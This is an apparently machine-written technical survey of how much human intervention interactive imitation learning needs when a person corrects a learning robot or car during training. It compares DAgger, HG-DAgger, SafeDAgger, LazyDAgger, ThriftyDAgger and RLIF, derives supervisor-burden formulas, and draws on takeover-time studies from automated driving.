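# How much human intervention the oversight of a learning agent needs

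## How people correct a robot while it learns

Human oversight of a learning agent means keeping a robot or program on course while it trains. A supervisor can watch the learner and take control when something goes wrong, or review what it did and mark what it should have done. Both kinds of intervention produce data from which the learner improves, but the human time they take determines how many machines one person can supervise and whether close oversight is practical at all.

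Most of the measurements come from robotics, in particular from interactive imitation learning, a family of methods in which the learner copies a supervisor who keeps correcting it during training. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) uses a typical task, in which a simulated robot arm has to pick up a ring from a random position and thread it over a fixed peg. At every time step, the simulation's state consists of the angles of the arm's joints and the position and tilt of the ring. The learner responds with an action, which consists of a movement of the gripper, a rotation, and a command to open or close. A policy is the rule that picks an action for each state. The supervisor controls the same arm from a keyboard and so has a policy too, which means their choices can be compared at each step. An attempt lasts at most 175 steps. Errors tend to occur at the grasp and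 when the ring has to go over the peg.

### Copying demonstrations, and how errors compound

The simplest way to train the arm is behaviour cloning. A person performs the task repeatedly, the computer records each state and the person's action, and a standard learning algorithm fits a policy that predicts the action from the state. Nobody corrects the learner afterwards. Hoque and colleagues recorded 30 demonstrations of the ring task, which gave 2,687 state-action pairs, and later added more pairs for the cloned policy. The policy threaded the ring in 24 of 100 attempts.

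The learner's own actions determine which states it sees next, so a small error can lead to larger ones. If it grips the ring slightly off centre, the ring hangs at an angle that no demonstration contains. The next action is then little better than a guess, and a few steps later the ring is wedged against the side of the peg. Ross, Melik-Barkhudarov and colleagues (2012) met the same problem in *Learning Monocular Reactive UAV Control in Cluttered Natural Environments*, with a small drone flying through a forest. Their human pilot steered around trees early, so the recordings showed mostly straight flight with trees off to the side. The learner's errors soon left it heading for a trunk at closer range than the pilot ever had, and the recordings contained no example of the hard turn it needed.

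Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the classical account of how fast such errors grow. Let a task last T steps, let each step cost between 0 and 1, and let ε be the probability that the cloned policy differs from the supervisor's choice in the states that the supervisor visits. Write J for the total expected cost of a policy. Then

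J(learner) ≤ J(supervisor) + T²ε.

One factor of T arises because the learner has T chances to make a first mistake. The other arises because, once off the demonstrated path, it may keep making mistakes for all the remaining steps. With an error rate of one in a thousand, the extra cost can reach 10 over 100 steps and 40 over 200 steps. Some constructed problems do show this quadratic growth, but it is a worst case, and the extra cost is lower on many tasks.

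Now measure ε in the states that the learner itself visits. The bound becomes

J(learner) ≤ J(supervisor) + uTε,

where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost of the rest of the task if the supervisor takes over straight afterwards. If a competent supervisor can recover within a few steps, u is a small constant and the extra cost grows only in proportion to T. With u equal to 1, the 100-step example gives 0.1 where the first bound gave 10. If one slip ruins everything that follows, u can be as large as T and the advantage is gone. (*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) belongs to a newer line of analysis that re-examines how cloning depends on task length.)

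### Labelling what the learner did

To get a small error in the learner's own states, someone has to say what the right action is in those states. DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, is the procedure that Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed for this:

1. Record demonstrations by the supervisor and train a first policy on them.
2. Run the current policy and record the states it reaches.
3. Have the supervisor label each of those states with the action that was right there.
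4. Add the labelled states to all the earlier data and train a new policy on the whole collection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then keep the policy that performs best in validation.

*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) presents this method as behaviour cloning with an interactive loop for collecting data. In the ring task, the training set now includes the wedged ring and the supervisor's correction. In early rounds, the supervisor's action can optionally replace the learner's at a random fraction of the steps, so that a poor first policy does not waste those rounds.

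Ross, Gordon and Bagnell tried DAgger on a racing game in which a kart can fall off a floating track. A person supplied the correct steering, and each round added one lap, or about 1,000 labels. After 15 rounds the kart no longer fell. Plain cloning did not improve with more laps, because a good driver's laps look much alike.

That result required about 15,000 labels. At five steering decisions a second, this is about 50 minutes of continuous attention for a single track in a simple game, and most of the labels were presumably for states where the kart was doing fine. The guarantee also depends on the error of the best available policy on all the states gathered over the rounds, including those that only a bad early policy would reach. If these states are hard to learn, the guarantee is weak.

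People are also worse at labelling than at driving. When the drone flew under its own control, Ross and colleagues found that the pilot could easily tell left from right but tended to turn too hard, since the joystick had no effect on the flight. The learner could pick up the habit. The pilot's reaction time also delayed the labels. The team drew a line on the video to show where the pilot's command would have pointed the drone, and let the pilot label recordings at a third of normal speed, so each minute of flight took three minutes to label. They also let the pilot take over to prevent crashes, although DAgger in its pure form would have used the data from those last moments.

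Laskey, Chuck and colleagues (2016), in *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations*, compared demonstrations with after-the-fact labels by having ten students teach a real robot to push one object clear of a cluster. After 20 demonstrations with a game controller, each student gave 40 more and also labelled 40 of the learner's own runs from half-speed video. Policies trained on demonstrations alone succeeded about 60% of the time, and those trained partly on labels about 40%. Five of the students then tried to reproduce, as labels, the commands they had given while driving the robot. The labels' correlation with the original commands was 0.60 for rotation and only 0.22 for extending the arm. Bad labels were probably not the only cause of the lower success rate, since the learner's mistakes had also led to situations that needed more complicated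 manoeuvres.

Laskey and colleagues also question how much DAgger gains when the labels are perfect. On 100 random grid worlds with a program as supervisor, DAgger beat behaviour cloning when the policy was a simple linear model. The two methods did equally well with deep decision trees, which could represent the supervisor's behaviour. So part of DAgger's original advantage came from the limited models used at the time.

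### Taking over

*HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) builds on the assumption that a person who labels badly when not controlling the robot may label better when controlling it. The learner acts while a supervisor watches. When the supervisor judges that the situation has become unsafe, they take over, steer back to safety without interruption, and return control to the learner. The computer records labels only during these takeovers. Kelly and colleagues object to DAgger's method of randomly mixing the supervisor's control with the learner's, because a driver whose commands only sometimes take effect feels something like a lag in the steering and starts to overcorrect.

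Kelly and colleagues tested the three methods on a two-lane road with stationary cars roughly every 30 metres, both in simulation and with a real car driving among simulated obstacles. All three methods started from a policy cloned from 10,000 human labels. Each then received five more rounds of about 2,000 labels, which came from further demonstrations for cloning, mixed control for DAgger, and human takeovers for HG-DAgger. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily, while DAgger became erratic in the later rounds, as the learner's share of control grew. On the real car, over about a kilometre of testing per method, the cloned policy had one collision and left the road six times. DAgger had one collision and left the road once, and HG-DAgger did neither. One more or one fewer event would change this comparison, and Kelly and colleagues treat the car results only as a reason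 for further trials.

The ring task provides firmer evidence. HG-DAgger succeeded in 57 of 100 attempts and cloning in 24, and Hoque and colleagues had given the cloned policy extra demonstrations to roughly match the human input to the interactive methods. When a physical robot had to route a cable around pegs, HG-DAgger succeeded in 10 of 15 attempts and cloning in none. Better models had evidently not brought cloning level with HG-DAgger on these tasks, at least with so few demonstrations.

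DAgger and HG-DAgger each used 2,000 labels in the driving test, but HG-DAgger's supervisor had to sit through more driving to collect them, because HG-DAgger gets a label only during a takeover while DAgger gets one from every step. Kelly and colleagues do not report the supervision time, but they warn that HG-DAgger is unsuitable wherever a person cannot quickly recognise danger and react to it.

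HG-DAgger is human-gated, meaning that the supervisor decides when an intervention starts and therefore has to watch all the time. In a robot-gated method, the learner or a program attached to it decides when to call the supervisor, who can do something else in the meantime. This introduces a new kind of error, because the learner may fail to call when it needs help.

### Experiments without people

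In many studies of these methods, a program that already performs the task well stands in for the human supervisor and provides the corrections. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell did this in their second game, Super Mario Bros., where the "expert" was a planning program that could read the game's internal state and simulate the future exactly. The practice continues in *Old Experience, New Lessons* (2026), which uses a simulated teacher whose actions are optimal so that comparisons are repeatable. Stand-ins save human labor and behave consistently, and they can show whether an algorithm can learn from a specified kind of correction.

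In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) had four people supervise six learning methods on two simulated tasks and ranked the methods by final success. They then repeated the comparison with three stand-ins for the human supervisors, and the ranking depended on which stand-in they used. A common design, which intervenes when the learner's current action looks poor, favoured HG-DAgger. A method based on reinforcement learning did better with a stand-in that intervened at random, and worse with the common design. Only the stand-in that intervened when the learner's progress had stalled produced the same ranking of all six methods as the human supervisors.

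Even that match is weak evidence, since it rests on one ranking from four people. The progress-based stand-in was also poor at predicting when a person would intervene. In held-out human data, people had intervened at fewer than one in five of the points where the program would have, though it still did better than the alternatives.

The quality of the corrections matters as much as their timing. When Teegavarapu and colleagues used stand-ins for the human that never failed the task, most methods learned quickly and HG-DAgger was competitive. With weaker stand-ins, the methods that copy corrections fell behind. A study that uses a perfect stand-in therefore makes these methods look better than they are, and will tend to underestimate how much human input a real deployment needs.

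Studies of demonstrations also find differences between artificial and human data. Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, trained more than 500,000 agents with adversarial imitation methods and concluded that artificial demonstrations are a poor proxy for human ones. According to *Physical AI* (2026), planning programs produce smoother, more direct motions than a human operator, and reinforcement learning may find strategies that no person would demonstrate. *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* (2025) calls for human data because synthetic data may lack the mistakes that real users make, even though its noisy synthetic demonstrations earned rewards close to the human ones (13.1 against 12.3 on one task). *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that results with simulated supervisors can differ from results with people.

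Experiments that use a program as a stand-in for a person entirely omit some of the burdens of supervision. A program does not get tired or bored, and it loses no time when it switches tasks. These experiments can count the corrections an algorithm used, but they do not measure the hours a person would have spent waiting to give them.

### What to count

The ring task shows why a single count cannot measure a supervisor's workload. In a successful training attempt, HG-DAgger used on average 1.5 interventions and 20 supervisor actions. ThriftyDAgger, the robot-gated method that Hoque and colleagues propose, interrupted the supervisor less often but required more work from them, with an average of 0.9 interventions and 44 actions. Its final policy succeeded in 73 of 100 attempts, compared with 57 for HG-DAgger. Neither count includes watching, and under HG-DAgger the supervisor also had to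 watch the 97 or so steps per attempt that the learner took alone. Hoque and colleagues combine interruptions and actions in a formula for supervisor burden, which also leaves out watching.

A low intervention count also means little unless one knows how well and how safely the robot performed. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in another survey titled *Physical AI*, point out that fewer interventions may reduce cost, but withholding help that the robot needs can undermine safety or leave the task unfinished. To determine how much oversight a learner needs, one therefore has to set a required level of performance or safety, then count the interventions, supervisor actions and hours of watching that training takes to reach it.

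## What one intervention costs

To add interventions and supervisor actions together, one needs a common unit, and the usual choice is time. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *LazyDAgger*, an earlier paper from the ThriftyDAgger team, define supervisor burden as the expected time that interventions take from a person during one attempt at the task:

B = L·C + D.

C is the expected number of context switches, which are changes of control between learner and supervisor. An ordinary takeover adds two, one in each direction. D is the expected number of actions the supervisor performs. L, the switching latency, is the time lost in one switch, measured in supervisor actions, so L = 30 means that one switch takes as long as 30 supervisor actions.

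Suppose a supervisor takes over ten times and performs two actions each time. That makes 20 switches and 20 actions, at a cost of 20L + 20. If the supervisor instead takes over twice and performs ten actions each time, the cost is 4L + 20.

| Latency L | Ten takeovers of two actions | Two takeovers of ten actions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 1 | 40 | 24 |
| 30 | 620 | 140 |

When switching is instant, the two patterns cost the same. At L = 30, the scattered pattern costs more than four times as much as the other, and switching accounts for 600 of its 620 units.

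*ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque et al.) defines the burden as B = C·(L + I). C now counts only switches from learner to supervisor, so it equals the number of takeovers. L is now the round-trip latency, and I is the average number of supervisor actions per takeover. For the ten short takeovers at a one-way latency of 30, C = 10, L = 60 and I = 2, so the burden is again 620. Using the one-way latency of 30 for L would wrongly give 320.

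On the ring task, ThriftyDAgger had fewer takeovers than HG-DAgger but needed more supervisor actions, so the comparison depends on L. By this formula, ThriftyDAgger burdens the supervisor less only if a round trip takes longer than about 40 actions.

### Why SafeDAgger keeps switching

LazyDAgger repairs an older robot-gated method, SafeDAgger, which Zhang and Cho (2016) introduced in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*. They designed SafeDAgger to need fewer labels because they expected DAgger's constant requests to exhaust a human driver quickly.

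SafeDAgger trains a classifier alongside the learner's policy, using states for which the supervisor's action is on record. A state counts as unsafe if the learner's action differs from the supervisor's by more than a threshold. Zhang and Cho compared only steering angles and ignored the brake. Once trained, the classifier predicts from the camera image, without asking the supervisor, whether the learner's next action would differ too much from the supervisor's. If it predicts "safe", the learner drives. Otherwise the supervisor drives, and only these states are added to the training data.

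Zhang and Cho measured cost as the number of queries to the supervisor. A hundred one-step takeovers therefore count the same as one hundred-step takeover, so nothing in the method discourages short ones. Switching was no burden in their experiments, because the supervisor was a rule-based program in a racing simulator.

In practice, SafeDAgger switches rapidly between the learner and the supervisor because it runs the classifier at every step and uses the same threshold to start and end a takeover. Suppose the arm is about to miss the peg and the classifier hands control to the supervisor. One good action may bring the predicted difference just under the threshold. Control then returns to the learner, whose policy has not changed, so the arm drifts again and the supervisor has to take over again. The classifier also makes mistakes, and wrongly classifying a single state as safe is enough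 to end a takeover early.

LazyDAgger still uses the classifier to call the supervisor, but it uses a different test to return control to the learner. While the supervisor is acting, the program directly compares their action at each step with what the learner would have done. It returns control only when the difference falls below a second, stricter threshold. The gap between the two thresholds prevents constant switching, as in a thermostat that turns the heating on at 18 degrees and off at 20. Hoque and colleagues set the return threshold at a tenth of the calling threshold on two simulated tasks and at half of it on a third.

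They also add random noise to the supervisor's actions before the robot executes them. The training data keep the supervisor's intended action, while the noise pushes the robot into nearby states from which the supervisor has to recover. This makes takeovers longer, with a wider range of corrections.

### How much LazyDAgger saves

Hoque and colleagues first compared the methods on three standard simulations of walking and running bodies, with a trained program as stand-in supervisor. LazyDAgger made 79% fewer context switches than SafeDAgger on HalfCheetah, 56% fewer on Walker2D and 46% fewer on Ant, and its policies performed at least as well. To find the latency at which the two methods cost the same, set their burdens equal and solve for L:

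L* = (D of LazyDAgger − D of SafeDAgger) / (C of SafeDAgger − C of LazyDAgger).

The break-even switching time is the number of extra supervisor actions LazyDAgger uses divided by the number of switches it saves compared with SafeDAgger. It is 0 steps for HalfCheetah, 4.3 for Walker2D and 7.6 for Ant. SafeDAgger takes less of the supervisor's time only if a switch is shorter than this. If a step lasts a twentieth of a second, 7.6 steps take under 0.4 seconds, and a person is unlikely to switch that fast. SafeDAgger also produced a worse policy than LazyDAgger on Ant, so part of its apparent saving there came from teaching the agent too little.

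These burdens leave out the supervisor's work during the tuning of LazyDAgger's thresholds. Hoque and colleagues acknowledge that tuning requires repeating the training with different values, and that every repeat uses the supervisor again.

The test with a person as supervisor used a real robot that had to smooth a crumpled cloth, align it and fold it into a triangle. The supervisor helped by clicking and dragging on a picture of the cloth. The test compares only the rules for switching, because the policies did not learn during it. Over ten trials each, SafeDAgger's rule led to 53 switches and 34 supervisor actions, and LazyDAgger's to 21 switches and 43 actions. SafeDAgger burdened the supervisor less if the latency of a switch was below 0.28 of an action, but it folded only two cloths, while LazyDAgger folded eight. Five of SafeDAgger's trials reached the limit of 15 actions because the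 supervisor's short takeovers made progress too slowly.

According to the paper's appendix, LazyDAgger's two thresholds were equal in this experiment, and no noise was added. The gain apparently came only from ending takeovers by comparing real actions instead of relying on the classifier. A simulated cloth-smoothing test, also with equal thresholds, had a break-even latency of 1.5.

Results were mixed on the ring task, which also had a human supervisor. During training, SafeDAgger needed 3.9 takeovers and 20 supervisor actions per successful attempt, and LazyDAgger needed 1.5 and 13, so LazyDAgger placed less burden on the supervisor whatever the latency of a takeover. Its policy also succeeded alone in 48 of 100 attempts, compared with 24 for SafeDAgger. But when Hoque and colleagues let the trained robots call for help, SafeDAgger completed 17 of 20 attempts and LazyDAgger 11, so a robot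 that rarely calls for help may also fail to call when it should.

### Labels, takeovers and demonstrations

The same arithmetic can be used to compare how much of a person's time each way of collecting data takes. The ring demonstrations contained about 90 actions each, while HG-DAgger's takeovers averaged about 14, so one takeover takes less time than one demonstration but yields less data. The table shows how long 90 recorded actions would take from each source. The relabelling estimate uses the drone pilot's pace of three minutes per minute of flight.

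| Source of 90 recorded actions | Switching is free | Round trip takes 60 actions |
|---|---|---|
| One demonstration | 90 | 150 |
| Takeovers of 14 actions each | 90 | about 480 |
| Labels for a recording, in one sitting | 270 | 330 |

The last row is a rough guess, since the drone pilot's pace may not carry over to a robot arm. It also assumes that the supervisor labels everything in one go. A learner that interrupts for one label at a time needs a round trip for every state, and 90 such labels would come to more than 5,000 units.

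With slow switching, an action recorded during a takeover takes about three times as much human effort as one recorded during a demonstration, not counting any watching. The learner has to learn correspondingly more from it to justify that effort. HG-DAgger's lead over behaviour cloning in the ring task suggests that learners do learn more from corrections, but it is unknown whether HG-DAgger would still outperform a cloned policy given three times as many extra demonstrations. Theoretical bounds on the number of interventions also have to assume some such ratio of effort.

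### How long a switch takes

All of this depends on L, but neither *LazyDAgger* nor *ThriftyDAgger* reports a measured value for it. The closest measurements come from research on automated cars, where a driver who has been doing something else must take over when the system reaches its limits.

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on the subject. It defines takeover time as the time between the car's request and the driver's first conscious input, such as turning the wheel by more than two degrees. The review cites an earlier analysis of 520 cases that found an average of 2.72 seconds, though the averages of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Within studies, a minority of drivers typically take much longer than the rest. *Slow ‘takeover time’ a potential hazard in driverless cars, tests show*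 (The Irish Times) describes one set of simulator tests in which times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds and people with a second task took much longer.

A driver can start using the controls before knowing what is going on. In the UK Department for Transport's *Regaining Situational Awareness as a User in Charge* (2025), 97 people in driving simulators took over after a few minutes of reading, eating, watching a film or playing handheld Tetris. Average takeover times ranged from 3.1 seconds with no activity to 5.3 seconds with Tetris. Many started driving with the film or game still running, and few checked their mirrors.

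Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017), in *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?*, measured awareness by showing 34 people animated motorway scenes lasting 1 to 20 seconds, then asking them to place the surrounding cars on a plan of the road and say how fast each was going. Placement stopped improving at viewing times of 7 to 12 seconds, but estimates of relative speed were still improving at 20 seconds. These people only had to watch, so someone switching from other work would presumably need longer. The paper also cites simulator research suggesting that a driver's control may take 20 to 40 seconds to settle fully after a takeover.

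The kart game has five steering decisions a second, so 2.72 seconds is about 14 steps and 20 seconds is 100. At L = 30, a switch would take six seconds, which is hardly a pessimistic estimate. For the cloth-folding robot, where one action is a whole pick and pull, 20 seconds might be only a few actions. LazyDAgger would still do better in both cases, but the size of the saving differs greatly.

Drivers are an imperfect model for robot supervisors because they sit inside the machine and already face the road. Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues (2021), in *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators*, argue that someone who connects to a distant vehicle has a different task, because they must first build a picture of a scene they are not in. That probably makes L larger. The driving studies also time only the switch to human control, whereas L in the burden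 formula covers the switch back as well, including the time the supervisor needs to resume their own work.

Equipment can also change the figure. In *Design and Evaluation of a Collaborative Teleoperation Interface for Multi-Operator Multi-Robot Systems* (Kenan, García Cárdenas and colleagues, 2026), eight pairs of people steered a drone and a ground robot through a simulated nuclear plant. Pairs in the same room took an average of 293 seconds with a shared display and 385 seconds when each person saw only their own robot's camera. The experiment did not involve a learner handing over control, but it suggests that a better view of the scene could shorten the time a supervisor needs to understand the situation. The kind of help the operator gives also matters. Mutzenich and colleagues describe a Nissan system in which the operator, instead of steering, draws a path around an obstacle for the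 car to follow.

### What the formula leaves out

Both formulas leave out fatigue as well as watching. They count the thousandth takeover the same as the first, although a tired supervisor is likely to be slower. Liang and colleagues note that fatigue, whether from heavy workload or long monotonous monitoring, can reduce a driver's capacity to regain awareness. Fatigue would then raise L over a shift.

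Interruptions can also disrupt the supervisor's other work. In *Human operator cognitive availability aware Mixed-Initiative control* (2021), a robot sometimes handed control to operators who were busy with a second task. They lost focus on that task, and some were frustrated. Operators did better at the second task when the robot detected that they were busy and kept driving itself. In the ten-person study that accompanied ThriftyDAgger, participants played a card-matching game while supervising three simulated robots. SafeDAgger interrupted them 22 times on average and LazyDAgger 10 times. Participants found fewer pairs with SafeDAgger (17.7 against 20.9), though the difference was small given how much individual scores varied. They also reported more frustration and mental load with SafeDAgger.

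The formula also leaves out the quality of the supervisor's actions. If the supervisor's control takes 20 seconds or more to settle, a two-second takeover contains only unsettled actions, and the learner copies them. This may be another reason to prefer fewer, longer takeovers. LazyDAgger's simulations could not test it because the stand-in supervisor was fully informed from the first step.

Finally, the formula leaves out harm that occurs before the supervisor is ready. Hoque and colleagues assume that the task can pause during a switch, which is reasonable for a cloth on a table. A car at 100 kilometres an hour covers about 75 metres in the average takeover time of 2.72 seconds, so it has to alert the driver well before it gets into trouble. From the warning times that various studies recommend, Liang and colleagues calculate that drivers need on average another 6 seconds on top of the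 takeover time. If the alert comes much earlier than that, drivers may dismiss it as a false alarm. International rules for automated lane-keeping give the driver 10 seconds to respond, after which the car stops. Mutzenich and colleagues point out that stopping does not always end the danger, because a car that has stopped in a line of traffic may need a remote operator to move it.

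## When people step in, and how good their corrections are

The burden formulas take the number and length of takeovers as given. If the supervisor decides when to take over, both depend on what prompts them to step in. What the learner gains depends on how soon the supervisor steps in and how well they act once in control.

### What prompts a takeover

The common stand-in supervisor takes over when the learner's current action looks poor, on the assumption that people do the same. Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLIF*, write this down as a rule. Let Q(s, a) be the value of taking action a in state s, meaning the total reward the supervisor expects to follow. The stand-in takes over with a high probability, such as 0.95, if

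Q(s, supervisor's action) > Q(s, learner's action) + δ,

and with a low probability otherwise. The margin δ sets how much worse the learner's action has to be. Only the present matters here, so a robot that has been stuck for ten seconds gets the same treatment as one that has just arrived in the same position. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that real people may not behave like this.

Teegavarapu and colleagues checked the assumption with eight people who already knew how to steer robots. Each supervised a simulated arm on three tasks while it learned by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a reward for success). People were in control for about 40,000 of the roughly 200,000 steps recorded across the 24 runs. To score the steps, the team trained a reference policy for each task and used it to estimate how promising each state and action was.

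By this yardstick, the robot's current action was about as good when people took over as when they did not. The difference lay in the recent past. Takeovers followed stretches in which the estimated value of the robot's situation had levelled off or fallen, and this held for every participant. Teegavarapu and colleagues therefore propose a stand-in that is likely to take over when

V(state now) − V(state k steps ago) < δ,

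where V is the value of a state and δ is now the least progress that the supervisor will tolerate. They chose δ and k, which could be anything from 1 to 32 steps, to fit the human data. On data held back from the fitting, the progress rule flagged 61% of the points where people had intervened, though most of its alarms were false. The current-action rule flagged 45%, and random guesses at the human rate 8%.

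This stand-in ranked six learning methods in the same order as four real users did. A random ordering would match only once in 720 times, so the match is unlikely to be luck. But three of the methods are close variants of one design, and two others learned almost nothing in the time allowed, so the order of those two at the bottom may mean little.

It is also unclear why takeovers follow stalls. People may be judging progress over several seconds, or they may notice one bad action and react late, and both would look the same in the data. According to the paper, participants intervened when the robot looked unsuccessful or was making too little progress. If they were told to do this, the finding partly reflects their instructions.

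*Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026), in which people supervised a car in simulated traffic, gives some support to both explanations. Sometimes the supervisor saw a mistake building up and waited to see whether the car would recover. At other times they did not react soon enough. Zhu and colleagues model this by adding up the learner's errors over a recent window and having the supervisor take over once the sum exceeds their tolerance. One grave error can then trigger a takeover at once, while small ones have to accumulate. This model seems more suitable for traffic, where a stall is rarely the main danger.

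Whether a supervisor steps in also depends on what they expect the robot to do, and the model in *MILE* (Korkmaz and Biyik, 2025) includes this expectation. In a study on a real robot, participants learned what it could do by watching it make three attempts, then intervened at a rate of 30 to 40%. The model predicted their interventions better than a neural network trained on data from earlier rounds.

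### How good the corrections are

HG-DAgger copies whatever the person does after taking over. To judge those actions, Teegavarapu and colleagues estimated how many steps the task would still take after each one and divided this by the number left after the best action, so a perfect action scores 1 and worse ones score higher. Demonstrations averaged 1.91 and corrections 3.16. Where the best action would leave 20 steps, an average correction would therefore leave about 63. Measured from start to finish, 83% of takeovers made slower progress than the reference policy would have, and 30% left the robot further from the goal. The human action was rated better than the robot's own in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections, depending on the participant.

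These scores come from a trained reference policy, so someone who grasps an object from the left may get a low score if the policy has only learned to grasp from the right. The learners' final policies did often settle on different solutions from those the supervisors had shown. The exact ratios therefore deserve little trust, but the same measure rated demonstrations clearly higher than takeovers. One likely reason is that a demonstration starts from an orderly position, whereas a takeover starts after the robot has got into difficulty.

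Corrections are worse still when the robot is hard to control. In *ROVE* (2026), from XPENG Robotics and three universities, an operator in a motion-capture suit takes over a humanoid robot, but first has to match the robot's pose. Even skilled operators began by hesitating, pulling the hand back or getting used to the robot's position. On both tasks, wiping a whiteboard and putting bread in a toaster, the policy trained with HG-DAgger did worse than one trained on demonstrations alone, and it often hesitated as the operators had.

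According to *AutoIntervene* (Tang and Zhi, 2026), operators may also keep control after the robot has recovered, which fills the training data with situations the learner already handles. In the paper's tests across seven tasks, average success was higher when control switched automatically than when the operator switched it.

If corrections are this uneven, a learner should perhaps treat them as hints. Teegavarapu and colleagues' method, Q-OIL, does this by adding a bonus to the reward for every step under human control. The bonus encourages the learner to try similar actions, and the reward for completing the task determines which ones it keeps.

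Reinforcement learning passes value backwards, from a state to the actions that led there. Because a bonus follows a takeover, an ordinary learner would come to favour the mistakes that prompted it. Q-OIL avoids this by keeping two value estimates. One includes only the task reward, and it alone passes value backwards. The other adds the bonus for the current step and guides the choice of action. The bonus loses its influence as takeovers become rarer.

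The team compared Q-OIL with an otherwise similar method without the bonus, using a two-armed robot that started from a pretrained policy. Q-OIL put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack in 50% of 30 attempts, and the other method never did. In a task that involved pouring coffee beans from a test tube, Q-OIL succeeded in 70% of ten attempts and the other method in 30%. During training, people controlled the robot for 18% of steps with Q-OIL and 25% with the other method in the backpack task, and for 11% and 24% in the bean task. Each figure apparently comes from a single training run.

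### What a late takeover fails to teach

Suppose a robot veers off its path and the supervisor takes the controls just before it hits a tree. As Zhu and colleagues point out, the robot then gets an example of how to avoid a tree but may not learn to stay on the path. It made the important mistake before the takeover, and HG-DAgger leaves that stretch out of its training data.

One experiment tested the effect of late takeovers on a simulated humanoid, with a program as supervisor. HG-DAgger learned from three equally large sets of corrections that differed in how late the program took over. The final policy earned a reward of 4,165 with short delays, 3,714 with average ones and 3,343 with long ones. Attempts ended early about three times as often with long delays as with short ones.

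A more direct test of timing seems at first to contradict this. In *TimelyDAgger* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), a simulated robot had to open a drawer, then grasp and place an object that lay in an unfamiliar pose. A program acted as the supervisor, taking over at one of six fixed time steps and finishing the attempt. Each version of the learner trained on the same number of supervisor actions. The trained policy succeeded 42% of the time when the supervisor took over immediately and 78% of the time when it took over at step 80.

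The two results are compatible because "early" means something different in each. For Zhu and colleagues, an early takeover comes soon after an error. In the drawer task, the earliest takeover came before the robot had reached anything difficult, so the supervisor spent much of the effort showing the robot what it could already do. The best moment to take over is probably just before the part that the learner cannot manage.

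Waiting for the agent to fail before stepping in can also produce a worse policy. Zhao and colleagues also simulated a supervisor who took over when the agent failed. In 12 of 15 comparisons with equal numbers of supervisor actions, the resulting policy did worse than one trained on complete demonstrations. By contrast, HG-DAgger came out ahead in the ring task, where a person chose when to take over.

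### Using the moments before a takeover

A learner can use the recorded steps before a takeover without asking the supervisor for anything more. In *Learning from Interventions*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2020) treat the last 15 steps before a takeover as bad, the learner's other steps as good enough, since the supervisor let it carry on, and the supervisor's own actions as examples to copy. Their program then fits a cost function that is low for the good steps, high for the bad ones, and lower for the supervisor's action than for any alternative in the same state.

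They also prove that a policy trained only to copy recoveries can become nearly perfect at recovering and still be arbitrarily bad at avoiding situations that require recovery. An experiment with a one-tenth-scale model car shows a milder form of this problem. HG-DAgger learned to take a right turn without collisions from 223 supervisor actions, fewer than the 311 that the new method needed, but its policy weaved. Its score for jerky steering was 0.0217, compared with 0.0135 for the new method and 0.0114 for the human driver.

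Treating the supervisor's silence as approval works only if the supervisor steps in promptly. In Zhu and colleagues' highway simulation, where people were often late, the policy trained by Spencer and colleagues' method crashed or left the road in every test, compared with 85% of tests for HG-DAgger's policy. On a roundabout, Spencer and colleagues' method did better, with 30% against HG-DAgger's 36%, so the damage depends on the task.

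To account for late takeovers, Zhu and colleagues ask the supervisor to grade the situation after each one, from 1 (a minor mistake) to 4 (too late to prevent a crash). The program then compares 30-step stretches of driving. It assumes that a stretch that led to a takeover was worse than one that an equally or more attentive supervisor let pass. The failure rate fell to 34% on the highway and 24% on the roundabout. But the highway policy required more than 2,200 takeovers, each with a grade, and neither burden formula includes the extra work of grading. When the program used the lateness the supervisor had been asked to aim for, instead of the grade they gave, the highway failure rate rose to 58%.

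RLIF, the method of Luo and colleagues, learns from the timing of takeovers and doesn't need to copy the corrections. The step just before a takeover gets a reward of −1, and every other step gets 0. Standard reinforcement learning then finds a policy that avoids takeovers. It also carries the penalty back to earlier actions, so nobody has to decide how many steps before the takeover were bad.

This could allow a learner to surpass its supervisor. Let V* be the value of the best possible policy, V(sup) the value of the supervisor's own control, and V(ref) the value of the policy by whose standard the supervisor judges the learner. Luo and colleagues prove that

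V* − V(learner) ≤ min{V* − V(ref), V* − V(sup)} + δε/(1 − γ).

Here ε measures how often the learner's choices differ from those of the other two policies, and each further step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by γ, a number below 1. The corresponding bound for DAgger contains only V* − V(sup). Someone who drives badly but judges driving well can therefore train a learner to drive better than they do. The proof assumes that people use the current-action rule to decide when to take over.

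Simulations with a two-legged walker show how much an agent can learn from the timing of takeovers. With a simulated supervisor that itself scored about 20 on a scale where 100 is excellent, RLIF reached 103 when takeovers followed the rule and 19 when they came at random. HG-DAgger reached 12. With a supervisor that walked superbly, the timing hardly mattered (RLIF reached 109 with the rule and 107 with random takeovers).

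A human supervisor also used RLIF to train a real arm to fit a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres. The arm succeeded in every test after 20 minutes of training, including resets and pauses. Yet RLIF failed to learn within 8,000 to 12,000 steps with the four users recruited by Teegavarapu and colleagues. The training may have been too short, or the users' takeovers may have fitted the rule badly.

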